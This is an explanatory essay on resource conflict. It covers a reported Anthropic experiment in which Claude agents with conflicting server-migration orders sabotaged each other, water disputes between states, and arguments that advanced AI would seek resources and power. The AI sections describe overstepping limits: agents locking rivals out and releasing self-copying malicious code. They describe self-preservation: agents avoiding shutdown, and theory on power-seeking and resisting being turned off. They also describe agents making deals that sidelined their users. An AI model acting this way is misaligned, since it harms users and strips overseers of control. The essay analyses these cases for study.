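### From overwriting to sabotage

Every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. An agent could easily reach this conclusion even if nobody meant it any harm. For example:

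1. The Rust agent installs its version of the program. The Go agent, following its own order, replaces it.
2. The Rust agent finds its version gone and puts it back, and the Go agent does the same.
3. After a few rounds, the Rust agent decides that someone is blocking it, and it blocks the Go agent in return.
4. The Go agent is now under attack, so if it suspected sabotage, it is right.

Replacing the program is only competition as long as neither agent knows about the other. It becomes conflict in the narrow sense when the Rust agent acts to stop a rival. Jeremiah Fowler, a security specialist quoted in TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war*, warns that two agents could cause a security incident simply because neither understands the other's intent or authority.

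The agents' sabotage became more aggressive over time. They stopped each other's programs, locked each other out of the server and released malicious code, some of which could copy itself.

A lockout works like a tag in Gathering, except that it can last for the rest of the game. Suppose each agent gets 3 points for completing its order and nothing for anything else. If all three agents hold back and draw lots, each gets 1 point on average. An agent that locks out two peaceful rivals gets 3, and one that holds back while a rival attacks gets nothing. If all three attack and each is equally likely to win, each gets 1 point on average, minus the damage from the fight. If the damage is small, an agent that cares only about its order does better by attacking, whatever the others do, although all three would do better by drawing lots than by fighting.

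Some of the agents took more than their orders into account. One running on Mythos Preview considered revoking the others' access, but noted that this would be very aggressive and might harm real colleagues. It weighed those concerns against the prospect of an endless fight that would leave the server unusable.

### Force, passivity and truce

Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended:

- *Force*: one agent settled the matter by locking the others out.
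- *Passivity*: all but one of the agents gave up.
- *Truce*: all three agreed on a way to end the conflict, such as standing down.
- *Not settled*: the four hours ran out first.

With Mythos 5, Anthropic's most capable model when it came out in June 2026, 98% of episodes (about 118 out of 120) ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended by force or were never settled. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly reached some kind of settlement within two hours.

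In many of the truces, the agents realised that the others were following conflicting orders and not hostile. They apologised in notes attached to their code, removed the malicious programs and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had behaved badly itself.

An episode could also count as a truce even if it had been violent earlier. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked the others out, then reversed the lockout and made peace. The 98% figure therefore doesn't measure how often Mythos 5 avoided force. An agent that has just shown it can lock the others out may also get better terms than if it had asked first.

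Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating and can resort to force more quickly. Similarly, the larger networks that Leibo and colleagues trained fought more in one game and cooperated more in the other.

All the groups faced the same incompatible orders, so the orders alone cannot explain why only some models usually made peace. Anthropic attributes the difference to Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failing to consider what the other agents wanted. That may be right, but the models also differed in their training, which can change how an agent treats its rivals.

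*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes how Claude lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals in the vending-machine simulation after Anthropic had trained it on business tasks and on resisting hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8.

### Would a second server help?

The agents were fighting over the state of the shared server, which could match only one agent's orders. They were not short of machine time, since each had its own machine for writing and testing code.

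One way to read the conflict is as a fight over an indivisible resource. Each agent needed the whole server, just as each of the three jobs needed most of a six-hour night, and enough extra servers would have let all of them succeed. The other reading is that the goals themselves were incompatible, so no number of servers would have helped. The choice between them depends on what the users wanted:

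| What each user wants | Would more servers help? |
|---|---|
| A working copy of the program in their language | Yes. With three servers, each user can have one |
| The existing backend rewritten in their language | No. It can't be entirely in Rust and entirely in Go |
| A benefit they expect from the language, such as speed | Perhaps not needed. One version might satisfy everyone |

If each user had only wanted a server of their own, adding a second would still have left one user without one. That user might not have needed a third server, because one machine can often run several programs at once.

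But the agents were ordered to migrate a particular backend. If the Rust agent had built its version on a new server and left the original in Python, it would not have followed its orders. An operator could have run all three versions and sent each a third of the requests, but then no migration would have been complete and someone would have had to maintain three programs. Taken literally, the orders conflicted logically, in Sales and colleagues' sense, because no state of the world could satisfy any two of them.

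The users' reasons might have been easier to reconcile than their orders. One user might have chosen Rust because the program was slow, and another might have chosen Go because the team already knew it. If a Go version were fast enough, it would satisfy both. Only the users could say whether they would accept this, so an agent has good reason to ask them before fighting the other agents.

The conflict can still be described as competition for control of the server, which was scarce. Administrator rights are an unusual resource, though, because all three agents could hold them at once and using them to edit a file did not use them up. They became a rival resource because each agent could use its rights to cancel the others', so only one agent could end up in control. Granting more administrator rights would only have given each agent more ways to attack, whereas adding apples made the agents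 in Gathering more peaceful.

Several of the specialists in TechRadar therefore recommend giving agents as few permissions as possible. Kevin Surace, who runs the security company Token, says that an agent should never be able to disable another agent's identity. That rule would prevent lockouts, but agents that could still edit the program could keep replacing each other's versions.

A lock would stop the overwriting. In another project, Anthropic had several copies of Claude divide programming work by writing a file to claim each task. If two agents claimed the same task, the second had to choose a different one. That works well when there are other tasks to choose from. On the contested server, the first agent to claim the backend would have carried out its order, and the other two would have had nothing useful to do. The result would be peaceful but would depend on which agent happened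 to start first.

### A contest that Rust was likely to win

In several episodes, the Mythos 5 agents settled the conflict by testing a version of the application in each language and agreeing to keep the one that performed best.

According to its published reasoning, one Rust agent liked the idea of a contest because it wanted all parties to agree on an objective criterion that anyone could check, and because it expected Rust to win. It called the proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled" and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The others accepted the contest, and afterwards the Go and TypeScript agents gracefully gave up the program.

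The choice of criterion could easily have decided the winner before any test began. Rust programs tend to run fast, Go is known for compiling quickly (turning code into a runnable program), and TypeScript is common in the part of an application that runs in a web browser. This suggests a different likely winner for each criterion:

| Criterion | Likely winner |
|---|---|
| Requests handled per second | Rust |
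| Waiting time after each change to the code | Go |
| Code shared with the application's web pages | TypeScript |

All three criteria are objective, and a reasonable person could defend any of them. With no way to divide the server, the agents could still compete over the rule for awarding it. Agents A and C would have had the same reason to lobby the administrator of their overnight machine.

Suppose a speed test gives Rust a 90% chance of winning and the other languages 5% each. The Go agent reduces its user's chance from 33% in a fair draw to 5% by accepting the test. It could have proposed a draw or a test of waiting times. Perhaps it didn't foresee the result, or thought any orderly ending was better than more sabotage. It may also have considered speed the right test, even for its own user.

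The contest had an advantage over a draw because it left the server with a program that had performed well. If speed mattered most to all three users, they might have chosen the same test themselves. But someone who favoured none of the languages would have been a better judge of which qualities mattered.

The losers also kept their promise, although resuming the fight might have given them another chance at the server. In the example of A and C, a similar promise failed because A could not trust C to keep it. The three agents were copies of one model, which may have made their promises easier to trust. Agents from different companies might be more suspicious or less reliable.

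### What the users lost

An unsigned blog post, *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), argues that the contest settled the conflict but failed two of the three users. Those two users' agents gave up their assigned languages in a deal the agents had made among themselves.

Only one of the orders could succeed, so at least two users would have been disappointed even without the contest. The contest took away the users' chance to decide who should go without, and on what grounds. The Go user might have had a good reason to reject a speed test, and the TypeScript user might have been happy to drop the request. In the overnight budget case, Omar and Rosa had told their agents in advance that they could give way.

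The 98% includes truces settled by contest as well as those in which the agents stop and ask a human, though only the second kind leaves this decision with people. Asking takes time, and Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs told TechRadar that human developers in this situation would send a message and might take days to settle the matter. Such a delay matters little for a migration with no deadline, and the original Python program could have kept running in the meantime.

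Anderson describes a related difficulty for companies that train agents. They want an agent to stay focused on its assigned goal instead of adopting a group's, but not to pursue it so eagerly that it takes extreme action. Training an agent never to concede would make fights like these harder to end, but if it concedes too readily, other agents can talk it out of what its user asked for.

The blog post recommends that the system halt work when orders conflict and return the choice to a human, and that someone other than the agents judge whether the work is finished. A coordinator with real authority could also have chosen one language before any work began.

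In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of 10 to 80 agents built text-based fantasy games, and naming one agent chief executive made little difference. The blog post attributes this to the chief executive's lack of power over budgets or other agents' work. But such power can't fully explain when leaders help, since some of the leads in the overnight budget could only advise and still improved the results.

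### One company and one scenario

The conflict was unavoidable because the researchers built it into the orders. Seemant Sehgal, founder of the security company BreachLock, told TechRadar that conflict is foreseeable when autonomous systems have competing objectives and the means to act on them. The experiment is more informative about how such a conflict ends, which is less obvious and differed greatly between models.

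With 120 episodes per model, the gap between Mythos 5 and the oldest models is too large to be due to chance. But every episode used the same scenario, so the results are a poor guide to other scenarios. The agents might have behaved differently if they had known about each other from the start, lacked administrator rights or worked for people they could easily reach. Every group also consisted of three copies of a single Claude model, whereas agents on a real server may come from different companies.

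Anthropic tested its own models and published the results as a blog post, without a formal paper or code. It had no obvious reason to exaggerate how badly they behaved, though Mythos 5's high truce rate is more flattering. No outside group appears to have repeated the experiment. *Agents of Chaos*, a set of academic case studies, also gave agents real tools, but each agent had its own owner and machine, so the design did not force them into conflict over one server.

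Outside comments are useful mainly for interpretation, and some don't match Anthropic's account. Krell said the agents did not report their malicious actions to their operators afterwards, but in many of the truces Anthropic describes, agents apologised in writing and asked for human help. Most of TechRadar's specialists also work for security companies, which can benefit from concern about unruly agents.

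### A fight over a shared folder

Anthropic says that behaviour seen in real use inspired the experiment, but does not identify the case. Two months earlier, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 had described an unplanned "turf war" among agents inside the company. Mythos 5 agents were solving maths problems, and a faulty set-up sometimes started several of them in the same folder. They shared files, tools and a limit on requests to an outside service.

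Many of the agents shut down others that shared their resources and tried to avoid being shut down themselves. Some mistakenly blamed what was happening on a safety filter that they thought was reading their reasoning. Anthropic monitors most of the model's internal use and found only one such episode, so these fights seem to have been rare there, at least among agents whose work rarely overlapped.

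Anderson expects that overeager agents could turn increasingly subtle mistakes into conflict, even when they are supposed to be cooperating. The shared folder was such a mistake. The agents could all answer correctly, so they had no reason to fight once each had the space and requests it needed. Separate folders and request limits should have ended that fight, but they would not have settled which language the three programming agents should use.

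## States that share rivers

Unlike the learning agents in Gathering, which could not talk and discovered the effects of fighting only by trying it, governments can negotiate before they fight, and they know that even a victory will be expensive. Rivers that cross borders are therefore a good test of whether scarcity is enough to make agents fight when they can foresee the consequences. According to *Tracking Conflict and Cooperation Over the World's International Freshwater Resources* (Caplan, McCracken and colleagues, 2023), 313 river and lake basins extend across borders, and 52% of the world's people live in them.

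### A flow worth 100

In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational states ever fight. War destroys lives and property, so both sides would be better off agreeing to the eventual settlement without fighting.

Suppose two states dispute a flow of water worth 100. Each would win a war half the time, the winner would take the whole flow, and each side would lose 20 by fighting. Each state therefore expects 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 from war. Any peaceful split that gives each more than 30 is better for both, from 31 and 69 to 69 and 31. Fearon used the same numbers for two people dividing $100.

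If one state is stronger, the range of deals that both prefer to war shifts in its favor but does not disappear. A state with a 70% chance of winning expects 50 from war, and its rival expects 10. Any deal that gives the stronger state between 50 and 90 is better for both than war, though it may be very unfair.

A drought might double the value of the same flow from 100 to 200. Each state would then expect 80 from war, and both would still prefer any split that gives each between 80 and 120. The range is still 40 wide, because its width equals the two sides' combined costs of war, but it has shrunk from two-fifths of the total to one-fifth, so the states have less room for mistakes. In the hawk–dove model, everyone fights once the prize is worth at least as much as an injury costs, but there is no such threshold for states that can make a binding agreement.

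Scarcity explains why the two states are in dispute, but not why they go to war. Fearon's argument assumes that leaders are rational, dislike gambling with their countries and bear the costs of war. If each leader personally bore only 2 of the 20, only splits between 48 and 52 would satisfy both. Fearon accepts that some wars are started by leaders who are irrational or sheltered from its costs, but he asks whether war could happen without them.

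### Three ways to fail over a dam

Suppose the upstream state plans a dam that would let it hold back the river. Fearon gives three reasons why even rational states might fail to agree: private information, commitment problems and indivisibility.

*Private information* is something one side knows and the other doesn't, such as how well the upstream state could defend the dam against an air raid. It can make both sides too confident. If each is certain of winning, each expects 80 from war, and no split of 100 gives both that much. With these costs, no peaceful deal satisfies both states once each puts its own chance of winning above 70%.

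The states could try to correct the mistake by telling each other what they know, but each has a reason to bluff. Suppose war would do either 20 or 10 in damage to the downstream state, and the upstream state doesn't know which. The downstream state will accept 30 if the damage would be 20, but it needs 40 if the damage would be 10. The upstream state keeps 60 for certain if it offers 40. If it offers 30 instead, it keeps 70 when the other accepts, but a refusal leads to a war from which it expects only 30. The lower offer is better on average as long as the chance of refusal is below one in four, so the upstream state can knowingly risk a war to keep another 10. The downstream state can't remove the uncertainty by saying that the damage would be only 10, because it would have just as much reason to say so if the true figure were 20.

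Fearon's historical example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff thought the chances were even if Japan attacked at once. Japan had much better information about both armies. But the Russians would not have believed boasts, and revealing its plan of attack would have made the plan less likely to work.

A *commitment problem* can cause war even if both sides know all the relevant facts. Suppose the river is worth 100 a year for ten years, and the dam will be ready in a year. Before then, each side would have a 50% chance of winning a war. Afterwards, the upstream state could cut off its enemy's water, and the downstream state's chance would fall to 20%. The winner of a war takes all the water from then on.

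- If the downstream state attacks now, it expects 0.5 × 1,000 − 20 = 480.
- If it waits a year, it can expect only 0.2 × 900 − 20 = 160 from a war, so the upstream state need not offer it more than 160 for the remaining nine years.
- Even if it gets all the water in the first year, waiting brings it only 100 + 160 = 260.

An equal split for ten years would give each state 500, which both prefer to war. But the upstream state would have no reason to keep to the split once the dam was ready, and no court or police force could make it. The downstream state therefore attacks, even though the two sides agree about the facts. As Fearon puts it, a declining state may fear the peace it will have to accept later more than any future attack.

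The risk of war depends heavily on the size and speed of the change. If the dam reduced the downstream state's chance only to 45%, that state could get as much as 485 by waiting, and the states could avoid war. Powell (2006) likewise attributes such breakdowns to large, rapid shifts in power.

Commitment problems can also arise when the first attacker has an advantage. If whoever strikes first wins 75% of the time, an attack is worth 55, so each state needs at least 55 to hold back, but there is only 100 to divide. Commitment problems can also arise when the disputed object is itself a source of power. Finland refused to give Stalin a few small islands in 1939, partly because it expected him to use them to demand more. A state that controls a river's headwaters might also find it hard to promise credibly not to demand more.

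Of his explanations for war, Fearon finds *indivisibility* the least convincing. Water is easy to divide by volume or by season. A dam seems harder to divide, but the upstream state could build a smaller one, sell some of the electricity cheaply to the downstream state or pay it compensation. Governments have often settled such problems with payments, as when the United States bought Louisiana from France. Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts.

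A lottery works for the dam as well. If the two states tossed a coin for the whole flow, each would expect 50 instead of 30, because the coin gives the same odds as the war without the losses from fighting. Powell argues that a range of deals better than war exists even when the prize is indivisible. The remaining problem is commitment, because the loser of the toss has to accept the result. Two of the three coding agents did accept a loss when they gave up the server after a speed test.

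None of these obstacles makes war certain. Egypt has repeatedly called the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam on the Blue Nile a threat to its existence, as The National's *How water infrastructure is increasingly being targeted in wars* (2026) recounts. Ethiopia still built and filled the dam, then opened it in 2025, without an Egyptian attack. Egypt may have thought that a war would be too expensive, or that the dam would weaken its position only slightly. Gartzke objects in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so chance partly determines which disputes become wars. Fearon himself concedes that uncertainty and the lack of a world government are always present, so they cannot explain on their own why only some disputes end in war.

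### Half a century of river disputes

To compare theories of resource conflict with events, Yoffe, Wolf and Giordano, in *Conflict and Cooperation over International Freshwater Resources*, collected every reported dealing they could find between states over shared rivers from 1948 to 1999. They scored each from −7, a formal declaration of war over water, to +7, countries voluntarily uniting over water. No event received either extreme score. Of the 1,831 events, 67% were cooperative, 28% were hostile and 5% were neutral, and more than half involved only words.

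Violence between states over water has been rare since 1948 and mostly confined to one region. UNEP's *The World's International Freshwater Agreements* counts 37 violent incidents, 30 of them between Israel and its neighbours, the last of those in 1970. States signed 157 water treaties in the same period. But wars over water have happened. *Water, war, and peace* (Gleick, 2026) describes a conflict over irrigation between the Mesopotamian cities of Umma and Lagash that lasted about a century, around 2500 BCE.

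Caplan and colleagues report a later version of the database with 6,400 interactions, 77% of them cooperative and 19% hostile. This version counts pairs of countries, so a treaty among five states counts as ten interactions. Counted the same way, 78% of the interactions in the earlier study were cooperative, so the share barely differs between the two versions. Hostile events have become slightly more common since 2000, and states have signed fewer treaties each year since the 1990s. The database now holds about 830 treaties and other legal documents, some from the nineteenth century, but only 14% cover a whole river basin.

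The earlier study also tested directly whether scarcity predicted how well states got on over water. The amount of water per person in a basin explained about 1% of the variation, which could easily be chance. Relations were about as good in dry regions as in most others. In the 11 basins with yearly rainfall figures, states cooperated slightly more in very dry years than in wet ones. The best single predictor, how friendly a country's relations were in general, explained only 12% of the variation.

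Rapid change seemed to matter more than dryness. Relations were unusually bad where an empire had broken up and a river once managed by one government suddenly belonged to several. Among basins with many dams, those with treaties had an average score of 4.2, compared with 2.5 for those without. Yoffe and colleagues suggest that conflict becomes more likely when a river or its management changes faster than the institutions around it can adapt. That fits the commitment problem well, since a dam can shift power quickly and a treaty can limit how its owner uses it. States that sign treaties may also have other reasons to get along, although their relations in the three years before signing were no friendlier than usual.

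These results don't show that shortages are harmless. Average water supply over decades can hide a severe shortage in one season, and a cooperative event may be a treaty that a strong state imposed on a weak one. Dry countries can also ease local water shortages by importing food instead of growing it. The geographer Tony Allan argued that grain imports helped Middle Eastern states avoid wars over water, since growing a ton of wheat takes roughly a thousand tons of water.

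### Why another count is full of violence

The Pacific Institute, an American research organisation, keeps a record of violence connected with water. Its *Water Conflict Chronology 2025 Update* (Shimabuku, Gleick and colleagues, 2025) lists 420 violent events in 2024, compared with 355 in 2023 and 21 in 2010. About 63% of the 2024 events took place within states rather than between them.

| | Database of river events | Water Conflict Chronology |
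|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | States that share a river | Anyone, including villagers, militias and armies |
| Peaceful dealings | Included | Left out |
| Disputes within one state | Left out | Included |
| Attacks on water systems during a war about something else | Left out | Included |

The World Bank found that cooperative events outnumbered hostile ones within countries too. The data it used counted both, because a record of violence alone cannot show whether cooperation is more common.

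In many of the violent events, nobody was fighting to get water. The Chronology classes water as a trigger of violence in 152 of the 420 events, as a casualty in 276 and as a weapon in 24 (some events are in more than one group). A better supply might well have prevented the fight over drinking water among refugees in Kenya's Kakuma camp, in which three people died, but more water in Ukraine would not have stopped Russia from attacking the Dnipro Dam. The wars in Ukraine and Gaza account for much of the recent increase, and wider news coverage may have added to it.

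Some newer figures count attacks on water systems rather than fights over water. The National reports 255 such attacks in 2025, using data from the conflict monitor ACLED. allAfrica's *Children At Risk As War Zone Attacks On Water and Sanitation* reports that UNICEF's count rose from fewer than 45 in 2021 to more than 135 in 2025.

The database of river events can understate violence that governments did not organise. In 1999 herders in Mali refused to let a horseman from Mauritania use a watering hole. He returned with his clansmen, and 13 people died in the fighting. This event has a score of −3 in the database, the same as building a dam over a neighbour's protests.

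Water therefore seems to cause more fighting among neighbours, herders and refugees than among governments. There are far more villages than states, so this doesn't mean that any given pair of villages is more likely to fight than a pair of states. But local groups often have fewer ways to wait out a shortage. A family whose well is dry needs water the same day, while a government can import grain for a year.

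### The Indus

The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960 is one of the best-known examples of states settling a dispute over water by agreeing in advance how to share it. India and Pakistan shared a basin that had been under British rule until 1947, and they negotiated the treaty over nine years with the World Bank's help. It gave Pakistan the three western rivers (the Indus, Jhelum and Chenab), which carry about 80% of the water, and India the three eastern ones (the Sutlej, Beas and Ravi). India may use the western rivers for some irrigation and for hydropower, with strict limits on how much water it stores.

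The treaty reduced the need for trust by giving each side whole rivers, so neither had to measure out the other's share every day. But the western rivers reach Pakistan through territory that India controls, so Pakistan still depends on India's restraint. The limits on storage are therefore important even though the volumes involved are small, because a large reservoir would let India withhold water later, like the dam in the example. The treaty survived several wars between the two countries.

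On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. The next day India put the Indus Waters Treaty "in abeyance" until Pakistan "credibly and irrevocably abjures" support for cross-border terrorism. Pakistan warned that it would treat any attempt to stop or divert its water as an act of war. In May India launched air strikes, and the two countries fought for four days.

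In this crisis, India used Pakistan's dependence on the rivers to put pressure on it in another dispute. A shortage of water was not the cause, since India's condition for restoring the treaty concerns terrorism and more rain would not meet it. Scarcity still mattered, because the threat would have had little force if Pakistan had water to spare.

Since suspending the Indus Waters Treaty, India has stopped sharing river data, attending the treaty's joint commission and taking part in its dispute procedures. The suspension has had a smaller effect on the water. India reportedly restricted the flow through two dams on the Chenab in May 2025, and the gates of one of them, Baglihar, were still closed more than a year later, according to Asianet Newsable's *Indus Waters Treaty to stay in abeyance till Pak ends terror*. Closing a small dam can change when water arrives, but it cannot hold back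 a large river for long. Hindustan Times' *17 months after abeyance* (2026) reports that India can use little more of the western rivers without new reservoirs, and Vatsa's *India-Pakistan Water Row* (2026) notes that large-scale storage or diversion is still years away.

A slow shift in power leaves more time for a deal than a sudden one, but it also gives Pakistan years in which it might decide to act before the reservoirs are ready. India cannot easily tell how serious Pakistan's warning is, because Pakistan has good reason to give that warning whether or not it would fight.

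### A treaty as something to fight over

India and Pakistan now disagree about the Indus Waters Treaty as well as the rivers it covers. The treaty contains no procedure for abeyance, and Outlook India's *Can India Legally Exit Indus Waters Treaty?* explains that it stays in force until both countries ratify another treaty to end it. International law lets a state suspend a treaty after a serious breach by the other side, or leave one after a fundamental change of circumstances, but India has not formally relied on either ground.

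India and Pakistan disagree even about who should settle their disputes under the Indus Waters Treaty. Pakistan objects to two Indian hydropower projects, Kishenganga and Ratle, partly because of how much water they can store. The treaty lets a neutral expert decide certain technical questions and a court of arbitration decide legal disputes. In 2022 the World Bank appointed both, though it warned that running both procedures at once would be difficult. India argues that the court is illegitimate and has refused to take part in its proceedings.

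In May 2026 the court ruled on storage limits, and on 31 August it held that the treaty remains in force and that India cannot suspend it alone. India rejected both decisions and by the autumn still considered the treaty in abeyance. *The river in between* (Khan, 2026) reports that Pakistan took the August ruling to the UN Security Council, and that experts gave the ruling more diplomatic weight than legal force.

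India and Pakistan made their own rules for sharing rivers, as the villagers did for Ostrom's alpine pasture. The villagers had an official who could collect fines, but nobody can fine India. The Indus Waters Treaty lasted for 65 years because both governments found it worth keeping, and it became fragile once India decided that suspending it was more useful.

### Droughts and heat

Research on climate gives scarcity a larger role, mostly in conflicts within countries. Edward Miguel, Shanker Satyanath and Ernest Sergenti (2004) studied 41 African countries from 1981 to 1999, where poor rains reduced economic growth. They estimated that a fall of five percentage points in growth raised the chance of civil conflict in the following year by about half. Because war also damages the economy, they used rainfall, which war does not affect, to isolate the effect of growth on conflict.

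In 2013 Solomon Hsiang, Marshall Burke and Edward Miguel combined 60 studies of climate and conflict. They measured climate changes in standard deviations, which show how much temperature or rainfall normally varies in a place. For each standard deviation towards hotter weather or more extreme rainfall, the typical estimate was a 4% rise in violence between individuals and a 14% rise in conflict between groups. For example, a 14% rise would increase a country's chance of conflict from 10% in an ordinary year to 11.4%.

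Other researchers dispute both findings. Antonio Ciccone (2011) argued that the African result depended on measuring year-to-year changes in rainfall, and that low rainfall itself had no reliable link with conflict. Halvard Buhaug and colleagues (2014) objected that the combined estimate treated overlapping studies as independent and very different conflicts as alike, and they found no clear general effect when they redid the analysis. Courtland Adams and colleagues (2018) added that researchers tend to study places already known for violence, which can make the link between climate and conflict look stronger and more general than it is.

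For a 2019 study, Katharine Mach and colleagues questioned experts with differing views, who estimated that climate had influenced between 3% and 20% of the risk of armed conflict within countries over the past century. The experts considered poverty and weak government more important. Their judgment seems a fair summary of the evidence, though the panel had only 11 members.

If climate does affect violence, it may do so without people fighting over water. Heat may make people more aggressive, which could explain some of the violence between individuals. Drought also makes fighting more attractive by lowering farm income. Suppose a young man earns 10 a week on a farm and an armed group offers him 7. He stays on the farm until drought cuts his earnings to 5. He may then join a fight over land, religion or who governs the country, which more rain would not directly settle.

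### When prices rise near a mine

When the world price of a mineral rose between 1997 and 2010, violence increased near the African mines that produced it. If low incomes encourage fighting, a rise in the price of something a region produces should reduce violence there. In *This Mine Is Mine!* (2017), Nicolas Berman, Mathieu Couttenier, Dominic Rohner and Mathias Thoenig divided the continent into squares about 55 kilometres wide and compared violence in areas with and without mines. They estimated that the general rise in mineral prices might explain up to a quarter of the average level of violence in African countries over the period.

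World prices depend mostly on demand elsewhere, so local fighting probably did not cause the increases. The people near a mine weren't short of the mineral. The deposit was as large as before but had become more profitable to control. A high price can reflect scarcity on the world market, but the manufacturers who wanted the metal were not fighting over it.

More apples made the agents in Gathering peaceful because each could pick only so many. An armed group has no such limit because it can sell whatever it seizes, so a second rich mine might give it more to fight over. Oeindrila Dube and Juan Vargas (2013) found both patterns in Colombia, where violence rose in coffee-growing areas when the price of coffee fell and in oil-producing areas when the price of oil rose. Coffee employs many people, whose wages fall with its price, while oil employs few but brings in revenue that armed groups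 can steal.

The bargaining account still leaves open why two groups would fight over a mine when they could share the income. Berman and colleagues found that a group that gained control of a mining area went on to commit more violence elsewhere, probably because the mine paid for weapons and recruits. A group that let its rival hold the mine, even in return for half the income, might therefore face a much stronger rival the following year.

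## Advanced AI and the world's resources

A mine is useful to an armed group whatever the group is fighting for. Some writers on AI make the far broader argument that matter, energy and computing power help with almost any goal, so capable agents with quite different goals would all compete for everything within reach. This competition could start without a drought or a dam, because such agents could find a use for any amount of these resources.

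### From a chess robot to the whole planet

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) used the example of a chess-playing robot to make the argument. He argued that unless its designers took special precautions, the robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. It would do this without disliking people. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he listed the basic resources as space, time, free energy and matter.

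The argument has four steps:

1. An agent prefers whatever achieves more of its goal or makes success more likely.
2. Extra resources usually do that. More computing power lets the robot look further ahead in a game, and more money buys it chess books and tutors.
3. The supply is finite, and other agents hold or use part of it.
4. If the robot's goal gives those agents no weight, it has no reason to spare them, except that dealing with them peacefully may be cheaper.

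People might try to switch the robot off, or use energy that it wants. They are also made of matter that it could use for other things.

*Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that agents have reason to acquire resources early, because they can then use them for longer and keep others from getting them. Omohundro also expects agents to become more efficient, but an agent that always wants more won't seek fewer resources as a result. For example, a chess robot that needs half as much energy per game can use the same total energy to play twice as many games.

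The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its usual form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His *orthogonality thesis* holds that an agent with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal, such as calculating the digits of pi. His *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that agents with a wide range of final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate goals, including survival and the acquisition of resources. Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives", but Bostrom points out that an agent needn't feel any urge to act on them, just as people file tax returns to stay out of trouble without having a drive to file them.

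In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns first the Earth and then much of the observable universe into paperclips. He considers catastrophe a plausible default outcome of building a machine far more intelligent than people.

### Burning the bits next door

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) turns the argument into a mathematical model. It divides the universe into regions and gives an agent a goal that depends on the state of each one. In the simplest example, the Bit Universe, each region is a row of 0s and 1s. The agent can "burn" a 0 or a 1, which gives it a unit of energy and permanently replaces the digit with a useless X. It can also spend a unit of energy to change a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0.

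Suppose there are two regions of four bits each. The agent's home region starts as 0 0 0 0, and the agent gets a point for every 1 there at the end. Its score doesn't depend on the region next door, where people live and have arranged the bits as 1 0 0 1.

| Plan | Home at the end | Next door at the end | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave next door alone | 1 1 X X | 1 0 0 1 | 2 |
| Burn everything next door | 1 1 1 1 | X X X X | 4 |

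The agent doubles its score by destroying its neighbours' region. This need not be conflict in the narrow sense, since the agent isn't trying to stop or harm anyone and would burn the region even if nobody lived there.

The people's region isn't safe even if the agent cares about it a little. If the agent also values 1s there, though less than 1s in its own region, it will change the 0s there to 1s or burn them. Its best plan leaves at most one 0 there, so the people lose the pattern they wanted.

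The general result covers any resource. If an agent can take resources from a region without a lasting loss, and those resources let it do better elsewhere than it otherwise could, every best plan involves taking something from that region. The exception is an agent that values the region's existing state more than what it could gain by taking the resources. In the example, an agent that valued the pattern 1 0 0 1 at more than 2 points would leave the pattern alone.

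The result depends on strong assumptions. The agent knows what every action will do and always finds the best plan. Its goal is a sum of separate scores for separate regions. Extra resources never harm it, and nobody can damage it unless the modeller builds that into the consequences of its actions. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that a real agent would have to use approximations, and that their model explains little about how several powerful agents would compete with each other. For example, if the people next door could retaliate, the agent might lose more than the 2 points it gained by burning their bits.

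### Keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) examines what most goals have in common, instead of starting with one goal. Its agent moves between the states of a known world, and each state gives it some reward. The paper defines the agent's *power* in a state as, roughly, how well it could do from there on average across many possible sets of rewards.

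Power in this sense grows with the number of options. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. On average, an agent stuck in one state forever gets 1/2, one that can stay in the better of two states gets 2/3, and one that can stay in the best of three gets 3/4.

Now suppose the agent stands at a fork, with one room on the left and three on the right, and can't come back once it chooses. The rooms contain rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, in any of 24 arrangements. The best reward is on the left in 6 arrangements and on the right in 18, so an agent that cares only about the long run should go right in three-quarters of them.

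Being switched off leaves an agent with fewer possible outcomes, which implies that most goals give it a reason to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, for example, a player that dies is stuck on the final screen, while one that survives can reach thousands of other situations. Turner and colleagues prove that most ways of assigning rewards to these situations favour staying alive, though few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

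Their proofs apply to agents that act optimally in a world with a finite number of states. The results about shutdown also assume that the agent cares about its average reward over an unlimited future. "Most goals" means most ways of rearranging the rewards among the states, with every arrangement counting equally. But developers don't pick goals at random, and Turner and colleagues accept that developers usually try to choose good ones.

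The theorems also don't prove the claim about resources. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, and say they don't yet understand when seeking power takes power away from other agents. An agent can keep its options open by making allies or staying out of a fight, as well as by seizing resources.

### Do random goals call for resources?

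Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also considers an agent with randomly chosen desires and reaches a more sceptical conclusion. He finds that rationality favours choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's desires, or lead to more choices later, but he finds no general bias towards acquiring resources. An earlier draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, gave no better than even odds that such an agent would choose to promote its own survival or gather resources.

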